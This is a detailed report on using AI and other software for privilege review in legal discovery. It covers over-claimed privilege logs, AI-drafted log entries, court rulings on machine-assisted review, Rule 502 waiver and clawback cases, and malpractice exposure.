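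| "Privileged" calls by the TREC review firm, in a difficult sample | 68% | A senior attorney |

By this measure, Amazon's log was less precise than a crude keyword list. The comparison is rough, because the collections differ and Amazon may have dropped, to end the dispute, some claims it could have defended. Judges also write opinions about the worst logs, so these cases can't show how often lawyers over-claim.

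They do suggest two reasons for over-claiming. One is that lawyers get the law wrong. The Sedona Conference reports that many judges who have read withheld documents conclude that lawyers understand little about privilege, and it calls claiming privilege for ordinary documents a common practice. The other is that over-claiming can benefit the party withholding documents. Chun thought Amazon had apparently wanted a tactical advantage. The company reached very different answers in its second review, once it had a reason to.

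A better tool would help with the first problem, because a language model can recognize that an email sharing a news article neither seeks nor gives legal advice. The tool would help much less with the second, because the party that benefits from over-claiming also chooses the tool, sets the cutoff and decides what to do with the flags. A party that didn't want to clear the documents in aiR's "Privileged Individual / No Privileged Content" category could withhold them all and blame the software.

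These cases therefore weaken the claim that a withheld document is probably privileged because a lawyer confirmed it. They are a reason to check the withheld documents a second time, but not to skip confirmation when four flags in five are wrong. Even a careless reviewer will clear some ordinary documents, whereas withholding every flagged document clears none. For the second check, a language model could search the withheld documents for any that neither request nor give legal advice, and a lawyer who had not made the original call could reread those. If the model were wrong about a document, the lawyer could keep the claim after a few minutes' reading.

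### Log entries that software drafts

Practitioners have been more willing to let software write the privilege log than decide what goes in it. According to EDRM, panelists at Legalweek 2026, a legal technology conference in New York, considered drafting log descriptions a "safe, low-risk winner" and classifying documents high-risk. HaystackID, which sells this kind of service, sponsored the session and one of its executives moderated, though the other speakers came from two law firms and The Home Depot.

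There are good reasons for the distinction. If a lawyer has already decided correctly that a document is privileged, a clumsy description does little harm and she can fix it. Nirav Shah, a lawyer at The Home Depot, said it is much faster and cheaper to give his attorneys 1,000 drafted entries to check against the documents than to have them type each one. The Sedona Conference estimates that preparing a privilege log in a complex case can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

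But the low risk depends on someone comparing each log entry with its document. Esther Birnbaum, the moderator, said her company had handled nearly 300,000 documents for a privilege log in just over one business week, in response to a government document request. At 30 seconds per document, checking every entry would take 2,500 hours, or six ten-hour days for about 42 lawyers. A large review team could do that, but a smaller one would have had to leave many entries unchecked.

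A well-written entry can also make a weak claim look sound. Take the test report that Paul Novak attached to his email to Ruth Adler, which is probably not privileged. Suppose the software flags it anyway and drafts this entry:

> Confidential technical report sent by P. Novak to R. Adler, in-house counsel, in connection with a request for legal advice about potential product liability.

Everything in the entry may be true, but it omits the key fact that the company made the report for its own business reasons before Novak asked Adler anything. A tired reviewer who reads only the entry will probably approve it. The opponent is also less likely to challenge it than a vague entry such as "valve report", which invites questions. Software can produce thousands of equally polished entries, so the weak claims no longer stand out.

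The opponent has few ways to check the log against the documents. In *Winfield*, the plaintiffs asked for a "quick peek" at all 3,300 or so logged documents to decide which claims to contest. Parker refused because a court cannot force a party to show its opponent privileged documents for that purpose, though she acknowledged that the city's log, like most, was "less than ideal" for judging the claims. The Sedona Conference found that logs rarely let the other side assess a claim and that judges almost always have to read the documents themselves. A misleading entry may therefore go unchallenged for the whole case.

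The risk also depends on when the reviewer sees the draft. Sam Sessler of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright told the Legalweek audience that loading drafted descriptions before the review starts can save time and may improve accuracy. It may well save time, but the reviewer then reads an argument that the document is privileged before she has decided, and agreeing with it takes less work than rejecting it. The software is then influencing the classification, the task that the panel considered high-risk.

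It would be safer for the reviewer to record her own decision first and see the draft only if she decides to withhold. She could also mark the passage where someone asks for or gives legal advice. In Novak's email she would mark his question about telling the customer, but she would find nothing to mark in the test report. Work product needs a different test, such as identifying the lawsuit the author was preparing for. A second lawyer could then compare a random sample of entries with the documents and count the entries that describe advice the documents don't contain.

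Sessler and Shah also suggested asking an AI tool to check the finished log for weaknesses, as the opponent's lawyer would. This takes minutes and should find vague entries, missing names and inconsistent claims. But a tool that sees only the log can't tell that a confidently worded entry is false. It might well accept Amazon's description of the executive's email, because the log doesn't show that the email contains a news article.

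## How courts and agencies have judged machine-assisted review

Since 2012, US courts have let parties use software to decide which documents are responsive, and they usually rule on the method during discovery. They tend to judge a privilege screen only after it has failed, when the producing party wants a document back and its opponent argues that careless screening waived the privilege. In both kinds of dispute, courts ask whether a party acted reasonably, but they place the burden of proof on opposite sides.

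### Three opinions on predictive coding

Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in Manhattan, wrote the three opinions that made TAR an ordinary way to find responsive documents. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), he became the first judge to approve it. At that time, TAR usually meant predictive coding, which relies on a trained classifier. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, describes the ruling as approving the tool for suitable large cases if the lawyers used a reasonable process with quality control and kept the cost proportionate to the case.

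In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck approved a TAR protocol that both sides had agreed on, and wrote that courts by then would allow a producing party to use TAR if it wanted to. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted to force the city to use TAR instead of keywords, but Peck left the choice to the city. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes the three opinions as making TAR acceptable, then routine, then the responding party's choice.

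Under these workflows, software could already keep a document from the opponent without anyone having read it. If the model scored the document as not responsive and the sampling results were acceptable, the party did not produce it.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In 2026 a court considered a language model in the same role. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service accuse the company of monopolizing its market. On May 15, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and disclosed that it would run Relativity's aiR on the matching documents. When they asked for details, LinkedIn explained that it had used no training set, that aiR would make the final responsiveness calls, and that people would check samples from each category of results. The search strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to classify.

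The plaintiffs wanted the court to ban the search strings and make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of 19 people. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in an order signed on June 30. The plaintiffs had not shown that any string was too narrow, and the files of just two of the 19 people came to about 800 gigabytes. She told both sides to discuss the strings within 21 days.

The plaintiffs also asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the tool's predictions. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes Beeler's two reasons for refusing. First, an earlier order in the case required a party only to disclose that it intended to use TAR, and LinkedIn had done that, since aiR was "a form of Technology Assisted Review". Second, courts dislike "discovery on discovery", meaning requests for information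 about how an opponent searched its files. A party seeking it must show a specific deficiency in the production, and these plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents.

As ComplexDiscovery observes, this puts the requesting party in a difficult position because only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion. The plaintiffs would have to find a gap some other way, such as by noticing that half of an email thread is missing. That can work; Everlaw's *TAR Case Law* lists *Winfield*, the New York housing case described earlier, among cases in which the receiving party identified problems with a TAR production.

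WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) advises parties that want error metrics to write specific disclosure requirements into their discovery protocol before discovery begins. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) describes *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the two sides agreed on a protocol that treats generative AI as a separate category of review.

Peck and his co-author call *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness calls. They note that the plaintiffs never challenged that use, so Beeler did not have to decide whether a language model was accurate enough. Her order binds no other court. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, consider her silence significant because in 2012 many lawyers doubted that courts would accept even predictive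 coding. They seem right that attitudes have changed, but the order gives a lawyer little to cite if an opponent challenges the tool.

Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal has been more guarded. According to ComplexDiscovery, it declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms* in December 2025. It considered the technology neither experimental nor generally inappropriate when used to supplement human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

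Neither ruling settles how to screen for privilege. Beeler's order does not describe the privilege review that would follow LinkedIn's responsiveness review.

### Rule 502(b) after a leak

For privilege, the main test is Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b). Before Congress enacted it in September 2008, federal courts disagreed about what happened when a party disclosed a privileged document by mistake. A few held that only an intentional disclosure could waive privilege, and a few held that any disclosure did. Most looked at how careful the party had been. The rule adopts this middle position. It covers disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, and the privilege survives if the party can satisfy three conditions:

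1. The disclosure was inadvertent.
2. The holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent disclosure.
3. The holder promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error, including following the clawback procedure where it applies.

Inadvertence is usually the easiest element to show, but releasing documents unread could make it harder. Suppose a team samples its unflagged set, calculates that up to 12,400 privileged documents may remain, and releases the set anyway. Its opponent could argue that the team chose to disclose them. The disclosure was probably still inadvertent, because the team did not mean to disclose any particular privileged document. Otherwise a party that measured its error rate would be worse off than one that never measured it.

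Most disputes about screening concern the reasonable steps to prevent disclosure. The rule does not define them, but the advisory committee that drafted it wrote an explanatory note, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article V. Privileges* (2023) reprints. The committee listed factors that courts had used before, none of them decisive:

- the precautions the party took
- how long it took to correct the error
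- the scope of discovery
- the extent of the disclosure
- fairness

In its note on Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), the Advisory Committee listed the number of documents and the time available among the factors that bear on whether a party took reasonable steps to prevent inadvertent disclosure. It also wrote that, depending on the circumstances, a party that screens for privilege with "advanced analytical software applications and linguistic tools" may be found to have taken those steps.

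That sentence is the strongest official support for software in privilege review, but it is heavily qualified. The committee finished the note in November 2007, long before modern language models, and did not say how accurate the software must be or whether a lawyer must check its results. But it did not limit the sentence to software that only flags documents for a lawyer. The committee also quoted a court's warning that insisting on "record-by-record" privilege review could impose costs out of proportion to what was at stake.

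The duty to rectify does not require a party to search its production again for mistakes, but the party must follow up any obvious sign of one. If it fails the test, it loses the privilege only for what it disclosed, because under the note an inadvertent disclosure can never waive privilege over other documents on the same subject.

### Seventy keywords and 165 documents

The leading case warning against untested screens is *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.* (2008), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland decided a few months before Congress enacted the rule. The defendants had an expert run about 70 keywords over the files that software could search. They said they read the flagged documents but only the title pages of files that software couldn't search. The other side received 165 documents that the defendants later claimed were privileged, and it alerted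 the defendants to them.

The defendants suggested that the disclosed documents came from the unsearchable files, and blamed a lack of time. The plaintiff answered that all the documents contained searchable text, and that it had searched the production in about an hour with an ordinary desktop tool. Magistrate Judge Grimm found that the defendants had waived privilege under either account. His test, which resembles the one Congress later adopted, required the party claiming privilege to prove that its precautions were reasonable. The defendants did not identify their keywords, show that the people who chose them were qualified to design a search, or show that anyone had tested the results. Grimm called sampling "the only prudent way" to test a keyword search, according to the ABA Journal's *E-Discovery Disclosure Goof Waived Attorney-Client Privilege, Judge Rules*.

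He wanted qualified people to plan the search, test it for quality, and be ready to explain the method to a court. He did not hold that a lawyer should have read every unflagged document. A party using a language model could meet his demands if it kept its instructions, its entity list, its sampling results and a record of who made each choice.

The defendants had also made their position worse by dropping their request for a court-approved agreement that disclosure would not waive privilege and telling the court they would review each document. Many of the 165 documents were not privileged anyway, including pictures of benches and a discovery request the plaintiff had written.

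### The faulty index in Mt. Hawley

Felman Production, an alloy maker in West Virginia, claimed $39 million from its insurers for lost business after a transformer failed. During discovery, it gave them an email in which a manager discussed with a lawyer whether to have customers sign backdated sales contracts. The insurers used the email to seek permission to accuse Felman of fraud.

Felman had done more than the defendants in *Victor Stanley*. According to e-Discovery Team's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2010), quoting Magistrate Judge Stanley's findings, Felman's lawyers chose privilege search terms, tested them on the company's emails, and read every document that was both relevant and potentially privileged. But the vendor had split the data into 13 database files, and the software built an incomplete index of potentially privileged material for the fourth, so the search missed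 documents there. The software's manufacturer could not explain the failure. Felman later identified 377 privileged documents it wanted back, 328 of them from that file.

In *Mt. Hawley Insurance Co. v. Felman Production* (May 2010), Stanley found that the disclosure was inadvertent and that Felman had acted promptly to correct it. But she held that Felman had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, partly because nobody had sampled the outgoing documents, so Felman lost the privilege in the email. In *Felman Production, Inc. v. Industrial Risk Insurers* that July, Judge Chambers of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia affirmed this ruling. He left the other 377 documents for Stanley to consider further, though he thought Felman had probably waived privilege in those too.

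Chambers went further than Stanley. He wrote that the results alone showed Felman's precautions were unreasonable, so he did not need to consider the details of its screening or the faulty index. About 30% of what Felman produced was irrelevant, including car manuals and personal photographs. It had also released what he called thousands of privileged communications, though earlier in the same order he had put the number at nearly a thousand.

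This reasoning is risky for anyone who relies on a good recall figure. Gronvall's keyword list had almost 95% recall, yet it would have leaked about 28,200 documents, and a judge who looked mainly at the count could call that careless. The number of leaks is some evidence of how careful a party was, but it also depends on the size of the collection, and the rule concerns the steps a party took before it knew the result. Irrelevant photographs are weaker evidence still, since a team that is careless about relevance can still be careful about privilege.

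### Whether a sample would have helped

In his e-Discovery Team article, Losey thought the ruling too harsh and argued that a random sample would not have caught the problem. He estimated that Felman had produced about 5.5 million files, which would make the 377 documents about 0.007% of the production (he printed a figure roughly ten times smaller). At that rate, a random sample of 1,500 files would have had about a 10% chance of including any of them.

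He is right about a single sample drawn from all the files. But if the 13 database files were equally large, about 0.08% of the documents in the fourth were privileged but unflagged, and a sample of 1,500 from that file would have had about a 68% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling all 13 files this way would have meant reading 19,500 documents. At $5 each, that would have cost about $97,500, which seems affordable in a dispute over $39 million.

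An easier check was also available, because the damaging email was on Felman's privilege log and so somebody had already recognized it as privileged. Stanley criticized Felman and its lawyers for apparently not running simple searches for other copies. A search of the finished production, using a newly built index, could have found them before the insurers did. A team using a language model can do the same by searching the outgoing set for copies or near-copies of documents that lawyers have confirmed as privileged. It should also check that the number of documents it sent to the model matches the number that came back with a result.

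In both cases, lawyers or their client read the documents the search terms flagged, but the party still lost the privilege. The judges wanted to know how the party had tested the documents it left unread.

### Screens that did not cost a party its privilege

A party that relied on keywords did better in *Rhoads Industries v. Building Materials Corporation of America*, decided by a federal court in Philadelphia in November 2008. Rhoads had disclosed more than 800 privileged emails. The judge criticized its preparation and thought most of the usual factors favored waiver, but he considered losing the privilege too severe a penalty in the circumstances. He let Rhoads keep it for the emails it had logged in time.

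In *Fuller v. Interview, Inc.* (2009), a federal court in New York found no waiver where the party had taken reasonable steps and disclosed very little. Neither decision establishes what a well-tested software screen must look like, so the committee's note is still the better authority for using one. The two results suggest that a party that took reasonable steps and disclosed little has a good chance of keeping its privilege, while the outcome for a party with a poor screen may depend on the judge's sense of fairness.

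### No ruling on unread AI privilege calls

None of the rulings described here, up to December 2026, decides whether a party may let AI make privilege calls without a person checking them. The National Law Review counts four federal decisions from early 2026 on AI and privilege, including *Heppner* and *Warner*, but they concern whether privilege protects material that people created with AI. *Schulte* is closer because the software made final calls, but those calls were about responsiveness.

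A lawyer who wants to rely on autonomous privilege calls therefore has to argue by analogy from the relevance cases, the committee's note and the decisions on keyword screens.

### Whether acceptance carries over to privilege

The relevance cases offer less protection than they seem to, mainly because of who has to prove what.

| | Responsiveness review | Privilege screen after a leak |
|---|---|---|
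| Who must make a showing | The requesting party, of a specific deficiency | The party claiming privilege, of reasonable steps |
| Who is hurt if there are no test results | Usually the requesting party | The party claiming privilege |
| Who can see the mistake | Often only the producing party | The opponent, who has the document |
| Usual remedy | Search again or produce more | Return the document, or lose the privilege in it |

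LinkedIn was allowed to withhold its error rates. But if it later disclosed a privileged email by mistake and wanted it back, it might have to show the court how it had tested its privilege screen. A party that reads *Schulte* as permission to skip sampling could find it harder to recover such an email. Toal and colleagues point out that LinkedIn's position was defensible because of the sampling and validation around the tool.

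Missing a responsive document is also easier to fix than disclosing a privileged one, because the producing party can hand it over later. Grimm compared a court order after a leak of privileged documents to closing a barn door after the animals have run away. A tool that is good at judging relevance may be worse at judging privilege, which depends more on facts outside the document.

There is still a good argument that acceptance should carry over, at least for releasing documents. A party that leaks its own privileged email suffers most of the harm, so a court has less reason to interfere with its choice of method than when the party withholds evidence from someone else. The rule requires only reasonable steps, and the committee expressly mentioned software. The Sedona Conference also discusses TAR among the technologies for reducing the cost of identifying privileged documents. Even *Victor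 Stanley* and *Mt. Hawley* support the argument, because neither judge objected to the practice of producing unflagged documents unread. If a crude keyword list can be reasonable when a party has tested it, it is hard to see why a more accurate language model could not be.

The argument is weaker for withholding, because withholding a document as privileged requires a signed claim, while a party does not normally have to list or describe the documents it finds unresponsive. *Schulte* offers a partial parallel, since a call of "not responsive" also keeps an unread document from the opponent. But a court that accepts such calls has not decided that a lawyer can claim privilege based only on a machine's classification.

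So the permission to use software probably carries over, but without the presumption in its favor. A party planning to release documents unread therefore needs to test the screen as if it will have to explain the results to a judge, even though the opponent may have no right to see those results before anything goes wrong.

### Merger reviews and government investigations

Government agencies can demand more information about a company's software than the plaintiffs got in *Schulte*. When two companies plan to merge, the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may send them a "second request", a broad demand for documents. Since December 2016, the Division's model request has required a company that uses TAR to describe its method and give the Division access to documents the software marked as nonresponsive, according to Katten's *TAR Transparency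 Required in New DOJ Model Second Request*. Bloomberg Law's *Never Second Guess A Second Request* reports that the FTC's model request includes specific metrics and validation steps for predictive coding. The FTC also refuses to agree in advance that a list of search terms is sufficient.

The Division has been open to the technology. JD Supra's *Are You Facing the Prospect of a Merger* quotes Tracy Greer, the Division's senior lawyer for electronic discovery, who found after about a dozen negotiated protocols that TAR led to smaller productions with more relevant material. The Department of Justice also publishes a model agreement for predictive coding, but warns that the law does not require its terms and that predictive coding does not suit every investigation.

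Access to the nonresponsive documents helps the Division check the software, but it could disclose legal advice that no lawyer or privilege tool has screened for. A company that expected to produce only the responsive documents may have planned to screen only those for privilege. It should screen everything it plans to show the agency, including any samples.

A mistaken disclosure in a merger review can also be harder to contain. Rule 502(b) covers disclosures to federal agencies, so the company can keep its privilege if it took reasonable steps. But only a federal court can issue a Rule 502(d) order against waiver, and the order covers only disclosure connected with a case before that court. A merger review may never become a court case. A private agreement with the agency binds only the parties to it, so a customer who later sues over the merger could still argue that the company waived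 its privilege.

Companies under criminal investigation may have even less control. Mondaq's *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* says that prosecutors often demand details of TAR protocols and sometimes insist that a company run generative AI before narrowing the documents with search terms. It suggests responding with *Schulte*. Citing the case may persuade a prosecutor that searching everything costs too much, but a company that wants to keep the agency's cooperation may find it easier to share its test results than to rely on a civil discovery ruling.

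### The Serious Fraud Office

The UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) may seize privileged documents from the people it is investigating. The High Court considered its procedure for handling them in *R (McKenzie) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2016). SFO technical staff outside the investigation used search terms to find potentially privileged files among those seized. An independent barrister then read those files and decided which were privileged.

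McKenzie argued that people outside the SFO should also do the first sort. The court held that in-house technical staff could do it, but that the agency needed a system that could reasonably be expected to keep privileged material from its investigators until an independent lawyer had reviewed it. The SFO later used an AI tool to help find privileged documents in its investigation of Rolls-Royce.

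In this version of flag-and-confirm, an outside lawyer does the confirming. It handles the conflict of interest better than the Baltimore filter team did, because no government lawyer decides whether a flagged document is privileged. But the barrister reads only what the search terms find, and the remaining files can go to the investigators. If the list omits one of the suspect's lawyers, that lawyer's emails may reach the investigators without the barrister reading them. The suspect is often best placed to notice the omission, so it makes sense to ask the suspect for the names of all their lawyers before anyone runs the search.

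## When a privileged document gets out: recovery, malpractice and insurance

Suppose a customer sues the valve maker over the cracked valve. Ruth Adler, the company's in-house lawyer, emails the board a memo in which she estimates a 70% chance of losing and recommends settling for up to $4 million. She copies Mark Lowe, the consultant she hired for the case, but someone has wrongly marked his firm as privilege breaking. The software predicts "Not Privileged", no lawyer reads the memo, and the company produces it with the other unflagged documents.

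The company has a good chance of getting the memo back, but it will find it much harder to undo what the customer's lawyers have learned or to recover the loss from its own lawyers.

### Getting the memo back

The customer's lawyers may well notice the memo first, because they are searching the production for damaging documents. Under Rule 4.4(b) of the ABA's Model Rules, a lawyer who receives a document and knows, or reasonably should know, that the other side sent it by mistake must promptly notify the sender. The rule itself doesn't require her to return the document or stop reading it, though other law or a stricter state rule may. Rule 4.4(b) works best when the mistake is obvious, as with a lawyer's memo to the board about settlement.

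Once the company knows about the leak, it can use the clawback procedure in Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure:

1. The company notifies everyone who received the memo in discovery that it claims privilege, and explains why.
2. Each recipient promptly returns, sequesters or destroys the memo and any copies, and stops using or disclosing it.
3. A recipient who has already passed it on, to an expert witness for example, takes reasonable steps to retrieve it.
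4. A recipient who disputes the claim may give the memo to the judge under seal for a ruling.
5. The company preserves the memo until someone resolves the claim.

The second step is harder than it used to be, because the customer's lawyers may have loaded the production into an AI tool that has already summarized the memo. A summary that mentions $4 million does as much harm as a copy. The rule doesn't mention summaries, so the company's notice should ask for any summaries too.

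A clawback notice doesn't establish that a document is privileged. In *US v. Sikorsky Aircraft*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, the government clawed back a set of notes because the filename suggested that the author had made them to help her communicate with government lawyers. The defendants replied that they should be free to use the notes, which they said were not privileged. Adler's memo should easily qualify as privileged, as long as the company can show why Lowe received it.

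The customer can also argue that the company waived the privilege. Unless a court order covers waiver, the company must then meet the conditions of Rule 502(b), which include correcting the error promptly. Arnold & Porter's *When Waiting Equals Waiver* (2024) describes defendants in a False Claims Act suit who lost the privilege in 613 documents because they took more than two and a half years to identify them and ask for them back.

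A fast response may not be enough either. Steptoe's *Check Your Parachute* describes how a company, Arena, voluntarily gave federal prosecutors more than 22,000 documents, over 5,400 of them privileged. Arena realized this about a year later and sent a clawback letter within 24 hours, but in August 2026 a New York judge found that it had waived the privilege. Nearly a quarter of the production was privileged, which makes it hard to argue that anyone screened it carefully.

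Having a lawyer read each document could even make recovery harder. In *Frame-Wilson v. Amazon.com* (April 2025), a federal court in Washington State held that a disclosure is not "inadvertent" if a person wrongly coded the document as not privileged. According to Gibson Dunn's *New District Court Ruling Would Effectively Eliminate Clawbacks of Privileged Documents* (2025), Amazon had produced almost 14 million documents using some 160 reviewers. Under the court's ruling, the privilege in Adler's memo would be at greater risk if a lawyer opened the memo and misjudged it than if the lawyer never opened it.

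That result seems perverse, and other courts need not follow it. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Effective Use of Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) Orders* (2022) cites a 2011 Illinois decision in which the court asked only whether the production was a mistake, a test that a miscoded document would pass.

### What a Rule 502(d) order changes

A Rule 502(d) order prevents most of these disputes. Under the order, producing a privileged document does not waive the privilege in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. The judge can issue one without the consent of both sides.

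The order can protect even a party that did little or no privilege review, because waiver no longer depends on how careful the party was. The official note on Rule 502 says a court may provide for the return of documents "irrespective of the care taken by the disclosing party". Congress wanted parties to be able to plan a cheaper review without risking waiver if a judge later found the review unreasonable.

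With a suitable order, the valve maker would only have to show that Adler's memo is privileged and that the order covers it, so the wrong marking on Lowe's firm would no longer matter.

The Sedona Conference advises against limiting an order to "inadvertent" disclosures. Under such an order, the customer could argue that a company that knowingly produced unread documents had not acted inadvertently. Robert Hilson, a director at the e-discovery vendor Logikcull, reports in the blog post *Five ways to avoid getting sued for discovery malpractice* that some litigators add a phrase saying that the party's efforts to prevent disclosure don't matter.

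An order covers only attorney-client privilege and work product, so a government agency could not use it to protect records of its internal deliberations. It also doesn't cover earlier disclosures, or documents that a party chooses to use as evidence for its own side.

It also can't make the customer's lawyers forget that the board might pay $4 million. They can't quote the memo, but they can refuse every offer below that figure without giving a reason. A party that recovers a document may not recover every copy. Goldberg Segalla's *Argument that Plaintiff's Counsel Misrepresented Return of Privileged Memo Unavailing* describes a 1983 memo from an in-house lawyer at J-M Manufacturing, a pipe maker, to its president. J-M said it had produced the memo by accident and that the other side had claimed to return every copy. Ten years later a redacted version turned up in another case, and J-M lost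 its argument that the memo was still privileged.

Soon after Congress enacted the rule, Crowell & Moring lawyers Thomas, Cross and Barton suggested a sensible compromise in a 2009 National Law Journal article, in which a party has lawyers read the documents that would hurt it most and relies on the order for the rest. They also warned that a lawyer's duty of confidentiality still applies even if the court has ruled out waiver, so the client should know the risks and expressly approve the plan.

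At the Legalweek panel that EDRM reported on, Liz Gary of Morgan Lewis doubted she would use an AI privilege tool without such an order. The moderator replied that getting one was "just good lawyering" with or without AI. But many lawyers don't ask for one. A judge wrote in 2013 that "remarkably few lawyers" seemed to know the rule existed, and years later The Sedona Conference still found its adoption surprisingly slow.

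### Three lawyers and the same memo

If the leak costs the company money, the company may sue the lawyer who ran the review. It would generally have to prove that the lawyer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss a court can measure.

Three hypothetical lawyers each let Adler's memo out. The first read every document and wrongly cleared the memo. The second confirmed the software's flags and sampled the unflagged set. The third let the software make every privilege call and didn't test the results.

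All three owed the company the same duty, because it comes from the lawyer-client relationship, not the method of review. The main question is whether they breached it, which depends on what a reasonably careful lawyer would have done.

The first lawyer can argue that she used the most cautious method available, and one mistake in a long review isn't necessarily negligence. But she had the memo open when she cleared it, and if it was plainly legal advice to the board, an expert witness could easily testify that no competent lawyer would have done the same.

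The second lawyer never saw the memo, so the argument would be about her process. She can produce her sampling results and, if she was careful, the client's written approval of the plan. Confirming flags doesn't help her defense, because the memo was never flagged. Her weak point is the entity list, because if nobody asked Adler what Lowe's firm was doing for the company, the client could call that the breach.

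The third lawyer is in the worst position because she can't show why she trusted the software. If she had tested it properly on the same documents, her position on this memo would be much like the second lawyer's.

### Proving that the mistake mattered

Even the third lawyer might win on causation. The company would normally have to show that the memo would probably have been withheld if she had done her job. If the company argues that she should have sampled 1,500 of 6.2 million unflagged documents, that sample would have had about a one in 4,100 chance of including the memo.

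The company would do better to argue that a sample would have exposed a wider problem. If the wrong marking on Lowe's firm had caused the software to miss 20,000 privileged emails, the sample would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one. If the software had missed only 20, the chance would have been about 0.5%. So a lawyer who skips sampling is easier to hold responsible for a systematic failure than for an isolated one. Causation is easier to prove against the second lawyer if the breach was the wrong marking, because a correct marking would probably have led the software to flag the memo.

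The company must then prove its loss. Suppose it had hoped to settle for $2.5 million and paid $4 million. It claims the difference, but its former lawyers can point out that Adler's memo recommended paying up to $4 million. The best evidence of how the memo affected the negotiations is in the files of the customer's lawyers, which are also privileged.

California courts are strict about this. Verdict's *Legal Malpractice* (2012) quotes a state appeals court decision holding that a client can't recover merely because a better settlement was possible. Law firms use the same defense in other discovery cases. In a suit covered by Logikcull's *False certifications and phantom legal hold underlie Big Law malpractice suit*, the defendants said their former client would have had to settle no matter what they had done.

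Errors that end a case are easier to trace. Logikcull's *Malpractice Claims Await Lawyers Who Neglect Discovery Obligations* describes IQS, a company that lost by default for destroying documents and settled for $2.5 million. IQS then sued its lawyers, saying their negligence had led directly to the default and the settlement.

Failing to get a Rule 502(d) order could also make malpractice easier to prove. If the company lost the privilege in Adler's memo and the customer used it at trial, the company could argue that a short order would have kept the memo out. An order protects the lawyer as well as the client, because the remaining harm then comes mostly from what the customer's lawyers remember, which is hard to prove.

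### J-M Manufacturing v. McDermott Will & Emery

The best-known malpractice suit over a privilege review began in June 2011, when J-M Manufacturing sued the law firm McDermott Will & Emery in Los Angeles. McDermott had defended J-M in a False Claims Act case about the quality of its plastic pipes. Hilson and ACEDS staff (2011), in *Amid rising fears of e-discovery malpractice, huge law firm faces client lawsuit*, called it the first known suit against a law firm for failing to supervise contract attorneys and protect a client's privileged records in e-discovery.

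The review was a version of flag-and-confirm. McDermott hired a vendor, Stratify, to search 1.3 million electronic files for responsive and privileged material. The government found many privileged documents in the first production and sent it back. The second production used a new keyword list, and contract lawyers from Hudson Legal read the documents identified as potentially privileged, according to eDiscovery Daily's *Third Party Vendors Named in McDermott eDiscovery Malpractice Case*. J-M alleged that McDermott's own lawyers did only "limited spot-checking" of the contract lawyers' work and no further privilege review.

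J-M said that about 3,900 of the 250,000 documents that went out, or roughly 1.6%, were privileged. The government gave them to the relators. In May 2010, two months after J-M replaced McDermott, a relator's lawyers told the company they had documents that might be privileged. J-M asked for 3,400 of them back. eDiscovery Daily's *J-M Manufacturing Tries to Clawback Privileged Documents* recounts that the lawyers refused, saying J-M had waived the privilege by not taking reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure.

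More errors followed under the new law firm. In 2011 Stratify mistakenly released about 9,650 files that no attorney had reviewed, and the firm identified 500 allegedly privileged documents among them. By then J-M had a clawback agreement with all the relators, who were willing to destroy the documents. Logikcull also reports that a vendor had failed to run 180,000 records through the privilege filter. Better confirmation would not have caught any privileged documents in those records, because the filter could not flag records it never processed.

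McDermott called the suit baseless. According to ABA Journal's *Malpractice Suit Targets Quality of BigLaw's Temporary Lawyers*, the firm's spokesperson said that J-M had hired the contract lawyers itself and could not identify the documents that had supposedly harmed it. The first point challenges the duty to supervise, and the second causation and loss. J-M might also struggle to prove damages while the pipe case was still awaiting trial, according to eDiscovery Daily.

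The malpractice case moved to federal court, and J-M asked to have it sent back. It was still unresolved in February 2012, when LexisNexis' *Contracting for E-Discovery Competence* (2012) urged companies to rewrite their engagement letters in response. None of the accounts described here reports a judgment or a settlement, so the case illustrates the claims a client can make without showing whether a court would accept them.

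None of the malpractice suits described here concerns an AI privilege call, and the later discovery suits don't concern privilege. The absence of such suits doesn't show that the mistakes are rare. Logikcull suggests that firms often waive their fees to avoid a claim, and that clients have trouble finding another firm willing to sue over a process it also does badly.

### When not using software could be the breach

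Courts usually judge lawyers by what competent colleagues do, so a lawyer isn't negligent merely because she declines a new tool. But common practice is not always a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them. Courts tend to give more weight to customs in the professions than in other industries, but a lawyer who ignored a cheap, well-proven privilege tool could face the same argument.

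The argument would be strongest when people can't finish the review in time. EDRM reports Gary's example of a banking client whose lawyers had three months to review 10 million emails and attachments. At 50 documents an hour each, that would take about 300 lawyers working 50 hours a week. A lawyer who insisted on reading every document might have to miss the deadline or rush, and either could be a breach.

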